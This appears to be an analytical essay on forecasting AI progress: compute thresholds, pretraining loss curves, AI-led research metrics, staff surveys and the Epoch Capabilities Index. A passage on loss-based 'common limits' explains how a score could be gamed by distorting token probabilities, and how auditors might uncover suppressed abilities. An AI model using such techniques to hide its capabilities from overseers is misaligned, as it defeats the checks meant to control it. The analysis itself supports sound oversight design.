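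Extrapolating from GPT-4 shows how large the error could be. Outsiders estimate that GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train. According to Sarma and colleagues, training compute for frontier models had been growing four- to sixfold a year. At that pace, a leading model of early 2026 would have taken 1.3 to 4.3 × 10²⁷ operations. But some models that advanced the frontier that year used less than a tenth of the lower figure. Other developers may have stayed closer to the trend, since Kaplan's statement covers only Claude.

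Compute estimates that are too high also make better methods look less important than they are. Researchers usually estimate algorithmic progress, the ability to reach the same performance with fewer operations, as the improvement left after accounting for compute. If they believe a model used three times as many operations as it did, they credit extra compute with a threefold gain that came from better methods. Kaplan thinks algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years, although compute is still perhaps the most important resource for research.

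This is a problem for any law or report that uses a compute threshold to decide which models count. California's frontier AI law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so the best model in the world can fall outside the definition. A capability report that chose models by the same rule would leave out some of the strongest, and its chart would put the frontier too low.

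*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) warned that AI laws largely assume more advanced models will come from larger pretraining runs. Caputo was concerned because pretraining might be reaching its limits, with companies turning to reasoning models instead. That reason looks weaker now than it did in January 2025, because pretraining has since improved quickly again. The warning still holds, because a given level of ability now takes fewer operations.

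Patel and Han (2026) measured this effect on a small scale in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a publicly known recipe for building a model and a public collection of training text. They trained small models on different combinations of the two and compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data reduced the compute needed for a given performance 12-fold, and better recipes reduced it 3.7-fold. If the two gains multiply, the total is 44-fold over six years, or nearly twofold a year. At that rate, a model trained with just under a fixed compute threshold would perform as well as one trained with 3.5 times that much compute two years earlier. Leading companies keep their methods and data private, so their efficiency may have grown at a different rate.

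A report should therefore choose models by what they can do, for instance by testing every model whose index score is within a few points of the record. Compute is more useful for deciding which developers to watch. If the report gives a training compute figure, it should state whether the company disclosed it, whether it includes the later stages of training, and how wide the plausible range is.

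### What pretraining loss measures

The main advantage of tracking pretraining loss rather than compute is that loss also reflects better methods and data. A METR employee, speaking personally, makes this point in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). Much of the acceleration in AI research seems to come from getting more out of each operation, which a count of operations would miss.

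Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation. Someone runs the model on a text, looks up the probability it gave to each token that actually came next, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and averages the results:

*L* = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 50%, 25% and 40% to the correct token at three successive steps. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.92, so the loss, which is their mean, is 1.00. Companies also call this figure log-perplexity. Perplexity is *e* to the power of the loss, or 2.7 here, which means the model was about as uncertain as if it had to choose between 2.7 equally likely tokens. The inverse, 37%, is the geometric mean of the three probabilities.

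A good predictor is also a good compressor, because a file can store likely tokens in very short codes. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from training such a compressor on a very large amount of data. This is the argument for treating loss as a general measure of progress. Loss also doesn't depend on an answer key that may contain errors, and it isn't limited by the length of the longest task in a test. It does have a floor, because no model can predict every token of a text with certainty.

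OpenAI's curve, published on 22 November 2026, covers 13 models since GPT-3.5. The company measured their loss on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the points. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to February 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

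These small numbers cover a wide range of ability. GPT-4o, at about 0.904, gave the correct token a typical probability of 40%, and GPT-4.5 was at about 0.876. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68, where the typical probability is about 50%. Going from GPT-4.5's level to 0.70 would take eight years at OpenAI's old pace and less than fourteen months at the new one.

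Pachocki doesn't know what the new capabilities will be, and suspects that developers may not be testing for them today. Forecasters therefore still need to infer what a model can do from its predicted loss, and nobody has a reliable method for doing that.

A company knows a model's pretraining loss well before anyone else can test the model, because pretraining comes before the reinforcement learning and safety testing that precede a release. Anthropic answered OpenAI with its own curve, which goes back to the first Claude in 2023. According to 机器之心, the curve includes three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. The November model had a much lower loss, and its score on Anthropic's capability index was well above that of Claude Fable 5.2, the company's best public model. These three points are probably the most valuable on the curve for a forecaster, because public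 benchmarks won't cover the models until they are released.

### Equal loss and unequal ability

Kaplan first objects that pretraining loss doesn't reflect the reinforcement learning done afterward. The figures below come from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article. AECI is Anthropic's capability index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly equal to the next two | 130 |
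| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | nearly equal | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | nearly equal | 140 |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

The three Sonnet models gained ten points with almost no change in loss. From GPT-4o to o3, the index rose by 22 points while loss fell by 0.002, about a month's decline at OpenAI's old pace. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the OpenAI models in the table but scored 12 points below o3.

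Loss still seems to predict ability among models with similar later training. Neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.5 was a reasoning model, and the one with the lower loss scored ten points higher. One pair is weak evidence, but it fits Kaplan's statement that loss can forecast how strong a model will be straight after pretraining. However, later training changed a great deal between 2023 and 2025. According to Don't Worry About the Vase, GPT-5.2 had almost the same loss as GPT-4, which came out nearly three years earlier. A report that tracked only loss would have shown almost no progress at OpenAI while it developed its first reasoning models.

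In 2026 the mismatch went the other way. OpenAI's loss began falling much faster, but neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's index had a matching break in its trend. The Swedish news site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a research note of 5 December in which METR's researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use a long written answer. A model that reasons well over thousands of tokens can solve harder problems even if it predicts each token no better, and models can write at length on the tests used for the indices.

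If they are right, ability depends on two sources of progress, reasoning and pretraining. Reasoning could have raised the indices through 2025 while pretraining stalled, and pretraining could have become the main source in 2026 without changing the overall pace. METR offers this only as a possible explanation. Publishing the two series together would help test it, particularly if the report also included each model's score with a short answer and with a long one.

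### Whether the faster fall will last

The forecast depends on why OpenAI's loss began to fall faster. If AI has started to speed up AI research, the new pace may last or even increase. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues instead that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of human research at once. It also had unused computing power. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from about March 2026, code-named Spud, in similar terms. If so, much of the steep fall is catching up, and the loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has used up the backlog.

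Techkoll reports that METR thinks Anthropic's loss also appears to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. The difference may be partly because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's kept falling. The comparison gives some support to both explanations. OpenAI probably did have a backlog, but that can't explain faster progress at Anthropic.

Some of the break could also come from the measurement. The philosopher Toby Ord is concerned that the curve's shape is an artefact, and OpenAI acknowledges that its sample of held-out code is small. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the published figures may not correct for this. Don't Worry About the Vase doubts that an artefact explains the break. The tokenization change came two years too early to cause the break, although it could make the earlier part of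 the curve too flat or too steep. A second held-out sample, from a different kind of text, would be an easy way to check for an artefact.

### Why levels differ between companies

Anthropic and OpenAI each measured loss on their own code, so a lower loss at one company doesn't mean it has a better model. As oaoage explains, only the slopes of the loss curves can be compared.

Even on the same text, the loss figures would differ because companies divide words into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, so that the negative log probabilities add up to 90 for each. If one company's system divides the passage into 100 tokens and another's divides it into 125 shorter ones, their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.72. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's,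 so a naive comparison would make Anthropic's models look much closer to any fixed limit.

Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens solves this part of the problem. Slopes need the same correction, because if one model family uses 25% more tokens for the same text, its loss per token will fall only four-fifths as steeply, even if its prediction of the text improves just as fast. Until companies report loss per character, it is safer for forecasters to compare when the pace changes, or the percentage by which loss falls, than to compare raw slopes.

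Choosing the text is harder. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, expect that a third party could fairly easily build a shared dataset for all the companies. The text would have to be something no company had trained on, and the companies would have to give the tester access to token probabilities from their models before reinforcement learning. But a model trained mostly on code will predict code well without necessarily being better at anything else. Patel and Han's models had learned from different data, so they compared benchmark scores instead of loss and accepted more noise. A shared test would need several kinds of text, with a separate result for each.

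### When a measure becomes a limit

Pachocki proposes common limits based partly on pretraining loss. Before crossing the first limit, companies would have to reach a concrete milestone, such as a successor to current methods of monitoring a model's written reasoning. Further limits would follow. Pachocki acknowledges that loss is hard to compare across companies, isn't tied to tests anyone can act on, and doesn't capture progress outside pretraining, and that the lowest achievable loss is unknown.

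A company that publishes loss to show its progress wants the figure to be low, but under a limit on loss it would want the figure to be high without making the model less capable, which is not difficult to arrange. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme case of a model that never produces the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but it would assign zero probability to any token containing a Z, and because loss is calculated from the negative logarithm of that probability, its loss would be infinite.

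An auditor would notice that, but a smaller distortion could be enough. If a model with a loss of 0.70 were made to assign a probability of one in a million to the correct token in one case out of every hundred, each of those tokens would contribute 13.8 to the summed loss, and the average would rise to about 0.83. At OpenAI's 2026 pace, that would hide ten months of progress, and the model might work nearly as well as before.

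Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, thinks a company could easily raise perplexity while barely harming the abilities that matter. Davidmanheim replies that most other plausible measures would be easier to game, though a company intent on sabotaging its score on a given dataset could do so. Larsen and colleagues want technical auditors who can read the training code and data, and who can train the model a little further to bring out any abilities the company has suppressed. It may sometimes be unclear what counts as cheating, because a company might change its tokens, or train its model to predict several tokens at once, for good technical reasons that also raise the measured loss.

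Even companies that respond honestly can weaken the measure. Kaplan warns that a limit on loss would push effort into reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Lorica, drawing on Anthropic's reply, adds that companies could use the delay to find better training methods. These discoveries would accumulate without appearing in any published model, and capability could rise very quickly once the limit was lifted or broken. Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal because they think a delay is worth something even if progress is faster afterwards. But a flat loss curve during the delay would mislead forecasters in the same way as a test at its ceiling.

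Kaplan prefers to follow several measures together and to share data with other developers. For further protection, a report should mark on the chart the date when any limit took effect, because companies' incentives differ before and after it. It should also keep at least one measure that no rule depends on, and an outside body should hold the test data. If loss stops falling but that measure keeps improving, readers will at least know that loss no longer tracks progress.

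### Anthropic's measures of AI-led research

Better research methods lead to better models later, so AI's contribution to research should rise before capability does. Outsiders can't see much of this research. Anthropic has proposed three kinds of measure that a developer could publish, covering how much of its research is led by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power.

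Small increases in the share of research that AI leads matter more as that share nears 100%. Suppose AI did its part of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed. Research would go twice as fast with half the work automated, ten times as fast at 90%, and twenty times as fast at 95%. Going from 90% to 95% doubles the speed, just as going from zero to 50% does. A report should therefore give the share that still needs people, because readers can easily overlook the halving of a small remainder in a chart that approaches 100%.

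Figures on oversight help forecast speed only indirectly. They help readers judge the first measure, since work that an agent finishes and nobody checks may be wrong. They are also relevant to the question that prompted Kaplan's article, how to avoid AI improving itself without human oversight.

Compute allocation matters because researchers need chips to run experiments. If a company moves chips from serving customers to research, its progress can speed up without any improvement in its AI, and a forecaster who didn't know about the move might attribute the speed-up to automation. The allocation figure also supplements Epoch AI's estimates of total capacity, which don't show how much goes to developing new models.

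### From merged code to research speed

The most detailed public evidence on this subject is about code. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors added eight times as much code per day to the company's shared codebase as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to work out what this implies for research as a whole. The conclusions are Kwa's own, and some colleagues at METR disagree with them.

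Writing code is only part of a researcher's job. Kwa assumes that it took half of their time before AI, and uses a standard formula from economics, the Cobb-Douglas production function:

research output = (code)^0.5 × (other work)^0.5

If code rises eightfold and other work doesn't change, output rises by a factor of the square root of eight, or about 2.83. This formula fixes how easily code can replace other work, such as thinking and running experiments, so Kwa tries a more general version in which researchers move their time to wherever it is most valuable.

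The estimate depends little on how well code can substitute for other work. If it is a poor substitute, researchers will have cut coding to about 17% of their time, so they must write code 23 times as fast to produce eight times as much. They spend the saved hours on other work, and total output rises 2.75-fold. If code is a very good substitute, they will spend 95% of their time on it, at only 4.2 times the old speed, and total output rises 3.07-fold. The estimates are close partly by luck, because the eightfold rise in code is near the roughly 7.4-fold rise at which this assumption matters least. When Kwa assumes that AI helps less with the most important code, the estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7.

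The pace of AI progress will have risen less than this, because research also needs compute. Kwa cites a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which the pace is the product of researcher output to the power 0.55 and compute to the power 0.45. The table applies both formulas to Anthropic's quarterly figures, with compute held constant.

| Quarter | Code per person, relative to 2021–2024 | Implied researcher output | Implied pace of AI progress |
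|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Q1 2026 | 5.8 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Q2 2026 | 8.0 | 2.8 | 1.8 |

A headline figure of eight thus becomes a speed-up of less than two. That is compatible with Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that AI's effect was "well short" of doubling the pace of its progress. Anthropic uses that doubling as a threshold for judging risk, and by Greenblatt's formula researchers would have to become about 3.5 times as productive to reach it. Anthropic hasn't published how it estimates the pace, so it is hard for outsiders to tell when the company has reached the threshold. Kwa estimates that compute is currently tripling each year, which would raise the pace 1.6-fold without any help from AI.

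Lines of code are a doubtful measure of output, and Kwa discusses several ways they could overstate its growth. AI may use more lines to do the same thing. In a METR trial from early 2025, ten developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI. If the central estimate of 1.83 applied to Anthropic, its real increase would be about 4.4-fold, and researcher output would be close to double. People also use AI to write code they would never have bothered to write by hand, such as a tool that draws a diagram of a project's tasks. Some may also write more code because they enjoy it more than they used to.

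Kwa answers the first objection by pointing out that code per person more than doubled between the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, and AI-written code can hardly have become twice as wordy in three months. This is persuasive about that increase, but a good deal of the earlier rise to 2.5 could still be padding. Overall, Kwa estimates that coding agents alone have made Anthropic's researchers about 2.5 times as productive.

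Anthropic could narrow this range without revealing its research. It could publish how much time its staff spend on coding, which would show how far code replaces other work, and have experts judge whether a sample of recent code is as useful per line as older code. It should also keep the same definition of a contributor. Anthropic divides by everyone who has written code in the past twelve months, so its figure would fall if sales staff began writing occasional programs, even if the engineers were as productive as before.

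### Staff surveys as evidence

Developers also ask their own researchers how much AI helps. In March 2026, the median answer from Anthropic's staff was that AI let them produce four times their usual output. In Greenblatt's formula, that would mean a pace of 2.1, which conflicts with the company's statement the following month that progress was well short of doubling. Either one of the figures is wrong or the formula gives labour too much weight, but the staff's estimates of their own productivity seem the most likely source of the error. In METR's early-2025 study, developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. This was partly because they were inexperienced with the tools, so the error may not be as large among Anthropic's staff.

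In May 2026, METR reviewed a section of an Anthropic risk report that assessed whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research. Anthropic relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR considered the results weak evidence about overall risk because few people took part, the questions were too coarse, and their framing could influence the answers. Anthropic's summary also counted a missing answer as a negative one.

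A small survey can be unanimous even when a sizeable minority of the larger group disagrees. If 16 people chosen at random from a company all say no, up to 17% of their colleagues could still say yes, at the usual 95% confidence level.

METR also objected that the argument did not account for the possibility of AI speeding up research substantially before automating it completely. A yes-or-no question about replacing a colleague would miss such a partial speed-up. METR asked for more detailed answer options and for other evidence that would act as a leading indicator. It still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, based on later evidence, including its own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a major field of research.

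The most useful survey for a recurring report would ask the same people each time to estimate how long specific tasks from the previous week would have taken without AI. The company would publish the full distribution of answers, including the blanks. It could also time a few of the tasks, with and without AI, to measure how far off the estimates are. Even a large error would do little harm to a forecast of the trend if it stayed the same from one survey to the next. METR found in 2026 that developers were reluctant to work without AI even for an experiment, so a company that wants this comparison will probably have to pay for it.

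## Combining many tests into one scale

Benchmarks show what a finished model can do, which loss curves and staff surveys don't. But each benchmark tends to saturate within one to three years, as Epoch AI notes, so a longer series has to combine many of them.

The simplest way to combine scores is to average them, but that works only if every model takes the same tests. Suppose model X scores 90% on an easy test A and 20% on a hard test B, while model Y takes only B and scores 50%. X averages 55% and Y averages 50%, so X ranks higher, although Y did far better on the only test they both took.

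Saturation distorts an average even when the results are complete. If a report averages ten tests and the best models already score close to 100% on eight of them, a model that goes from 20% to 50% on the other two raises its average by only 6 points. The publisher can drop old tests or add harder ones, but then every average changes even if the models haven't.

### Estimating ability and difficulty together

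Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind avoid this problem in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* by estimating how hard each benchmark is at the same time as how capable each model is. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses the same formula:

score = σ(*α* · (*C* − *D*)), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*z*))

*C* is the AI model's capability and *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, both on the same scale. The logistic curve σ turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. Each benchmark has its own slope *α*, which determines how quickly scores rise around that point. The slope is steep if the questions are all about equally hard and shallow if they range from easy to hard.

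The formula comes from item response theory, a statistical method that estimates test difficulty and test-taker ability together, on one scale. Educational researchers developed it to compare students who had taken different exams. It is normally applied to single questions, but Ho and colleagues treat each benchmark as one large question with a score between 0 and 1, because many benchmarks have no question-level results. As a side effect, splitting a benchmark into two halves and entering them separately would make it count about twice as much, even though the questions and answers would be the same.

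The formula can place X and Y on one scale. With *α* = 1 for both tests, *C* − *D* is the natural logarithm of the odds of success. X scored 90% on test A, which is odds of 9 to 1, so X is ln 9 = 2.20 units above A's difficulty. X's 20% on test B is odds of 1 to 4, so X is ln 4 = 1.39 units below B's difficulty. With A at zero, X is at 2.20 and B is at 3.58. Y scored 50% on B, so its capability equals B's difficulty, 3.58. Y is therefore 1.39 units above X, and its predicted score on A is σ(3.58), or about 97%.

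| | Position on the scale | Score on A (difficulty 0) | Score on B (difficulty 3.58) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 2.20 | 90% | 20% |
| Model Y | 3.58 | 97% (predicted) | 50% |

Model Y's odds of success are four times model X's on both tests, so the 7-point gap between them on test A represents the same difference in capability as the 30-point gap on test B.

These three scores determine the three unknown positions exactly, so checking the result takes a fourth score. Suppose Y also takes test A and gets only 85%. No positions on the scale can reproduce all four scores, so the usual method, least squares, chooses the positions with the smallest sum of squared errors. Y's lead shrinks to about 1.15 units, and the formula still predicts 95% for Y on A, ten points too high. The curve is so flat near the top of A that correcting this error would require moving Y a long way, which would spoil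 the predictions for B. In a real dataset, errors like this one show where a single scale describes the models badly.

### Choosing a zero and a unit

We chose zero for test A in the example arbitrarily. If we add 100 to every capability and difficulty, the differences between them stay the same, and so do all the predicted scores. The unit is also arbitrary. If we multiply every capability and difficulty by ten and divide every slope by ten, Y's lead becomes 13.9 points instead of 1.39, but Y's predicted score on A is still 97%.

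A publisher has to choose the scale's zero point and the size of its unit. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, an old benchmark of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which put GPT-5 at about 2.65. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the ECI is instead stretched and shifted so that two well-known models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, score 130 and 150. Because these two scores are fixed, they have no error range, and any other model's range describes the uncertainty in its position relative to them.

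Ratios of ECI scores are therefore meaningless. A model at 165 isn't 10% more capable than GPT-5, since the same two models would have a different ratio on the scale that Ho and colleagues used. Changing the scale's zero or unit doesn't affect ratios of differences, so a gain of 10 points is twice a gain of 5 on any version of the scale, but it may not represent twice as much progress.

The slopes also become easier to interpret on the ECI scale. Epoch AI compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, with ARC-AGI, a set of abstract reasoning puzzles. Both benchmarks have a difficulty of 145.4.

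| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

The last row follows from the formula. Going from 20% to 80% multiplies the odds by 16, and ln 16 = 2.77, so the distance is 2.77 divided by the slope. Frontier scores rose 24 points between GPT-5 in August 2025 and Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, or 1.6 a month. At that pace, models would cross ARC-AGI's useful range in about eight months and WeirdML's in about 22. A publisher needs both steep benchmarks, which separate models that are close together, and shallow ones, which last longer.

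### How well one number fits the data

Ho and colleagues fitted their scale to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Testing every model on every benchmark would have given 6,802 scores, so about four-fifths were missing. They left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, because so few scores link a model only weakly to the others.

The gaps are systematic, because developers choose which results to publish and nobody runs a weak old model on the hardest new mathematics problems. For a table with such gaps, the Stanford AIMS Lab advises using a statistical model that handles missing data explicitly. The ECI formula doesn't penalise a model for skipping an easy test, but it can't correct for a developer that publishes only its best results. Epoch AI reduces that bias by running some benchmarks itself and by collecting results from independent leaderboards, which publish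 both good and bad scores.

A new benchmark's difficulty is also hard to estimate when nearly every model scores close to zero. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, so the predicted dates for models solving them are likely to be too late.

One number per model generally predicts scores fairly well. Predicted capability explained an average of 81% of the variation in scores (R²) for benchmarks with more than 40 results, and 71% for those with more than 25.

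Ho and colleagues also compared their scale with METR's time horizons. They used about 60% of the models to fit a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon, and tested it on the rest. The R² was 0.85. Among the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data for the same comparison, the median was 0.62, so combining the tests generally helped. The fitted relationship was

time horizon in minutes = *e*^(3.69 · *C* − 4.58)

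For o3 and Grok 4, which both had a capability of 2.51, this gives 108 minutes. METR measured 92 minutes for o3 and 110 for Grok 4. For GPT-5, it gives 181 minutes, while METR measured 137. The match is good for a scale that uses no information about how long tasks take people, although data from some of these models may have been used to fit the line.

The formula made larger errors where developers specialise. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, it predicted too high a score for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and too low a score for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. On GeoBench, a multimodal test (one that uses images as well as text), Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues treat this as weak evidence that Anthropic had concentrated on code and Google on multimodal tasks. They also cite a separate analysis of nearly the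 same data by Greg Burnham of Epoch AI. The strongest pattern he found was general capability. The next was a combination of strong coding with weak vision and mathematics, which he called "Claudiness".

These errors matter for forecasts of a particular skill. If a developer that specialises in code takes the lead from one that specialises in mathematics, the index may rise steadily while progress in mathematics pauses.

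### The record of November 2026

Claude Fable 5.2 set the current ECI record of 174 when Anthropic released the model on 9 November 2026. The previous high was 169, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Bogaart and colleagues report that 174 is above the trend for earlier reasoning models, but caution that it is a single data point.

Barry (2026) explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that Epoch AI changed its statistical method that month to get better-justified error ranges and to compare models directly. The old method looked for the single best-fitting set of capabilities, difficulties and slopes, while the new one produces many plausible sets. Epoch AI publishes the mean of each model's plausible scores, with a 90% interval that leaves out the lowest and highest 5%. To qualify, a model needs at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90%, since scores outside that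 range provide little information about its position.

The same set of plausible scores gives the probability that one model is more capable than another. GPT-6 Astra had a 99% chance of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1, but only a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5. We can therefore be confident that Astra was better than Fable 5.1, but there is a 28% chance that Opus 5.5 was better than Astra. A newspaper would probably omit this difference and describe Astra as ahead of both.

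The intervals still depend on technical choices. The new method describes the noise in scores with a beta distribution, which can't produce exactly 0% or 100%, so Epoch AI counts a perfect score as 99.9%. Tim H (2026) objected to this step a week after the change, in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*. The concern is plausible because a score's influence in a beta distribution depends on the logarithm of its odds, which is 6.9 at 99.9% but 4.6 at 99% and 9.2 at 99.99%. A perfect score doesn't show which of these values is right, and perfect scores are most common among the strongest models. A publisher should therefore calculate the index with two or three different values for a perfect score and state how far the top scores move.

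Intervals of this kind also don't account for the choice of benchmarks or for a developer's efforts to do well on them. Two models with narrow intervals could swap ranks if Epoch AI added five new coding tests.

### Whether equal gains are equal

According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, the ECI scale is linear, meaning a jump from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Epoch AI therefore treats a change in the slope of the trend as a sign of faster or slower progress. Gregory Lewis disagrees in an Effective Altruism Forum essay. He doubts that benchmark scores can do more than rank models, and he extends this doubt to every existing measure of AI capability, including the ECI and time horizons.

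To say that AI is improving twice as fast as before, we need a scale with equal intervals, like degrees of temperature. Lewis argues that the ECI's intervals come from the assumed shape of the curve. That assumption can change whether progress seems to have sped up or slowed down. Suppose three models, released a year apart, score 50%, 90% and 99% on the same test. On the logistic curve, the gains are 2.20 and 2.40 units, so progress has sped up by 9%. Statisticians also use an S-shaped curve based on the normal distribution, which looks almost the same and passes through the same three scores. On that curve, the gains are 1.28 and 1.04 units, so progress has slowed by 18%.

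Lewis thinks the choice between common curves is a fairly minor issue for the ECI as a whole, since it mostly changes the gaps between neighbouring models. The more serious problem is that people design benchmarks to separate the models of their own time. If new tests cover a narrower range of difficulty than old ones, the same gain in ability raises a model's score more on the new tests. The fit can allow for this with a steeper slope, but it can separate the effect of better models from the effect of narrower tests only by assuming that every benchmark's curve has the same shape.

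The mix of subjects may also have shifted. Many new benchmarks since 2024 have covered mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which reasoning models do best. Lewis finds that benchmarks released since 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones, on average. METR's original suite similarly combined a collection of very short tasks with one of longer tasks that probably separate models more sharply. Progress seems to speed up in both series in 2024, and Lewis suggests that a shared flaw in the tests could have caused this.

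Lewis thinks converting every test result to hours wouldn't settle which scale to use. Claude Opus 4.6 had more than twice the time horizon of Opus 4.5. If capability were proportional to hours, the advance from Opus 4.5 to 4.6 would be bigger than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5, which hardly anyone believes. Taking the logarithm of the hours avoids this conclusion, but then the choice of scale depends on what seems reasonable.

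Even if Lewis is right, forecasters can often do without equal intervals. They have three possible replies, and prediction is the best of them.

One reply is to tie the index to time horizons. According to Epoch AI, a gain of 5 points on the ECI roughly corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon when the index launched. "Twice as fast" then means that the time horizon doubles in half the time. The correspondence seems to have held up. GPT-5 scored 150 and had a horizon of 137 minutes. GPT-6 Astra scored 169, which is 19 points higher, or 3.8 doublings, and implies a horizon of about 32 hours. METR's November update put recent models such as Astra at about a working week. This is only a loose check, because METR had changed its tasks and an earlier ECI score of 166 for Astra would imply 21 hours. It also shows only that the two measures move together, not that either has equal intervals.

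Agreement between measures is weaker evidence if they share a flaw, as Lewis suspects the ECI and time horizons do. Measures built differently are a better check, and they don't all agree. According to Lewis, only WeirdML showed no acceleration in 2024. OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall much faster in 2026, but the indices showed no matching change in trend.

A scale can be useful for forecasting even if its points aren't equal amounts of intelligence, as long as its predictions keep proving accurate. A forecaster can extend a trend on the ECI scale, then use each benchmark's curve to convert the result into an expected score. At an ECI of 174, the curve for WeirdML gives about 91%, which can be compared with the actual result. When Ho and colleagues extended the trend from September 2024, just before reasoning models appeared, the forecast for the following year was only slightly too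 low.

A capability report should therefore name the unit whenever it describes the pace of progress. Readers can't check the claim that "AI is improving twice as fast", because it could be true on one reasonable scale and false on another. They can check that "the ECI rose twice as many points this year as last year" or that "the time horizon doubled in half the time".

### Scores by domain

The index needs an accompanying breakdown by domain, since two models with similar totals can have quite different strengths. Jaeho Lee of Epoch AI reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that, soon after its release, Astra scored 166 overall, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 overall but 167 in software engineering. A forecaster who used the overall score to judge progress in automated programming would have picked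 the wrong leader.

Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains how the institute calculates these figures. Epoch AI keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index, then estimates each model's capability again using only the benchmarks in one domain. A model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well on mathematics as a typical model with a general score of 160. The general index includes almost no cybersecurity tests, so for the cyber version Epoch AI adds 34 and fits the scale again.

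These scores show which models are unusually good in a particular domain, but not whether mathematics is improving faster than software engineering. Epoch AI scales every domain to rise at the same overall pace as the general index, which removes any long-run difference in pace between domains. Comparing their pace requires a separate series for each domain in its own units, such as time horizons on mathematics tasks and on coding tasks.

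Benchmarks also leave out much of ordinary work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. An earlier round used 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. None of the six models, including the two at the top of the ECI, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. A report could place a result like this directly under the index, so that readers don't mistake a record score for the ability to do a job.

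### CAISI's combined design

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the testing body inside the US Commerce Department, reported both an overall score and a domain profile in its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model. CAISI (2026) used nine benchmarks in five domains and gave each domain equal weight. The table shows one benchmark from each domain and the overall score, with its 95% confidence interval.

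| | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
| Software engineering (PortBench) | 78% | 60% | 44% | 41% |
| Natural sciences (FrontierScience) | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| Abstract reasoning (ARC-AGI-2) | 79% | 63% | 46% | no result |
| Mathematics (SMT 2025) | 99% | 94% | 96% | 92% |
| Overall score | 1260 ± 28 | 999 ± 27 | 800 ± 28 | 749 ± 46 |

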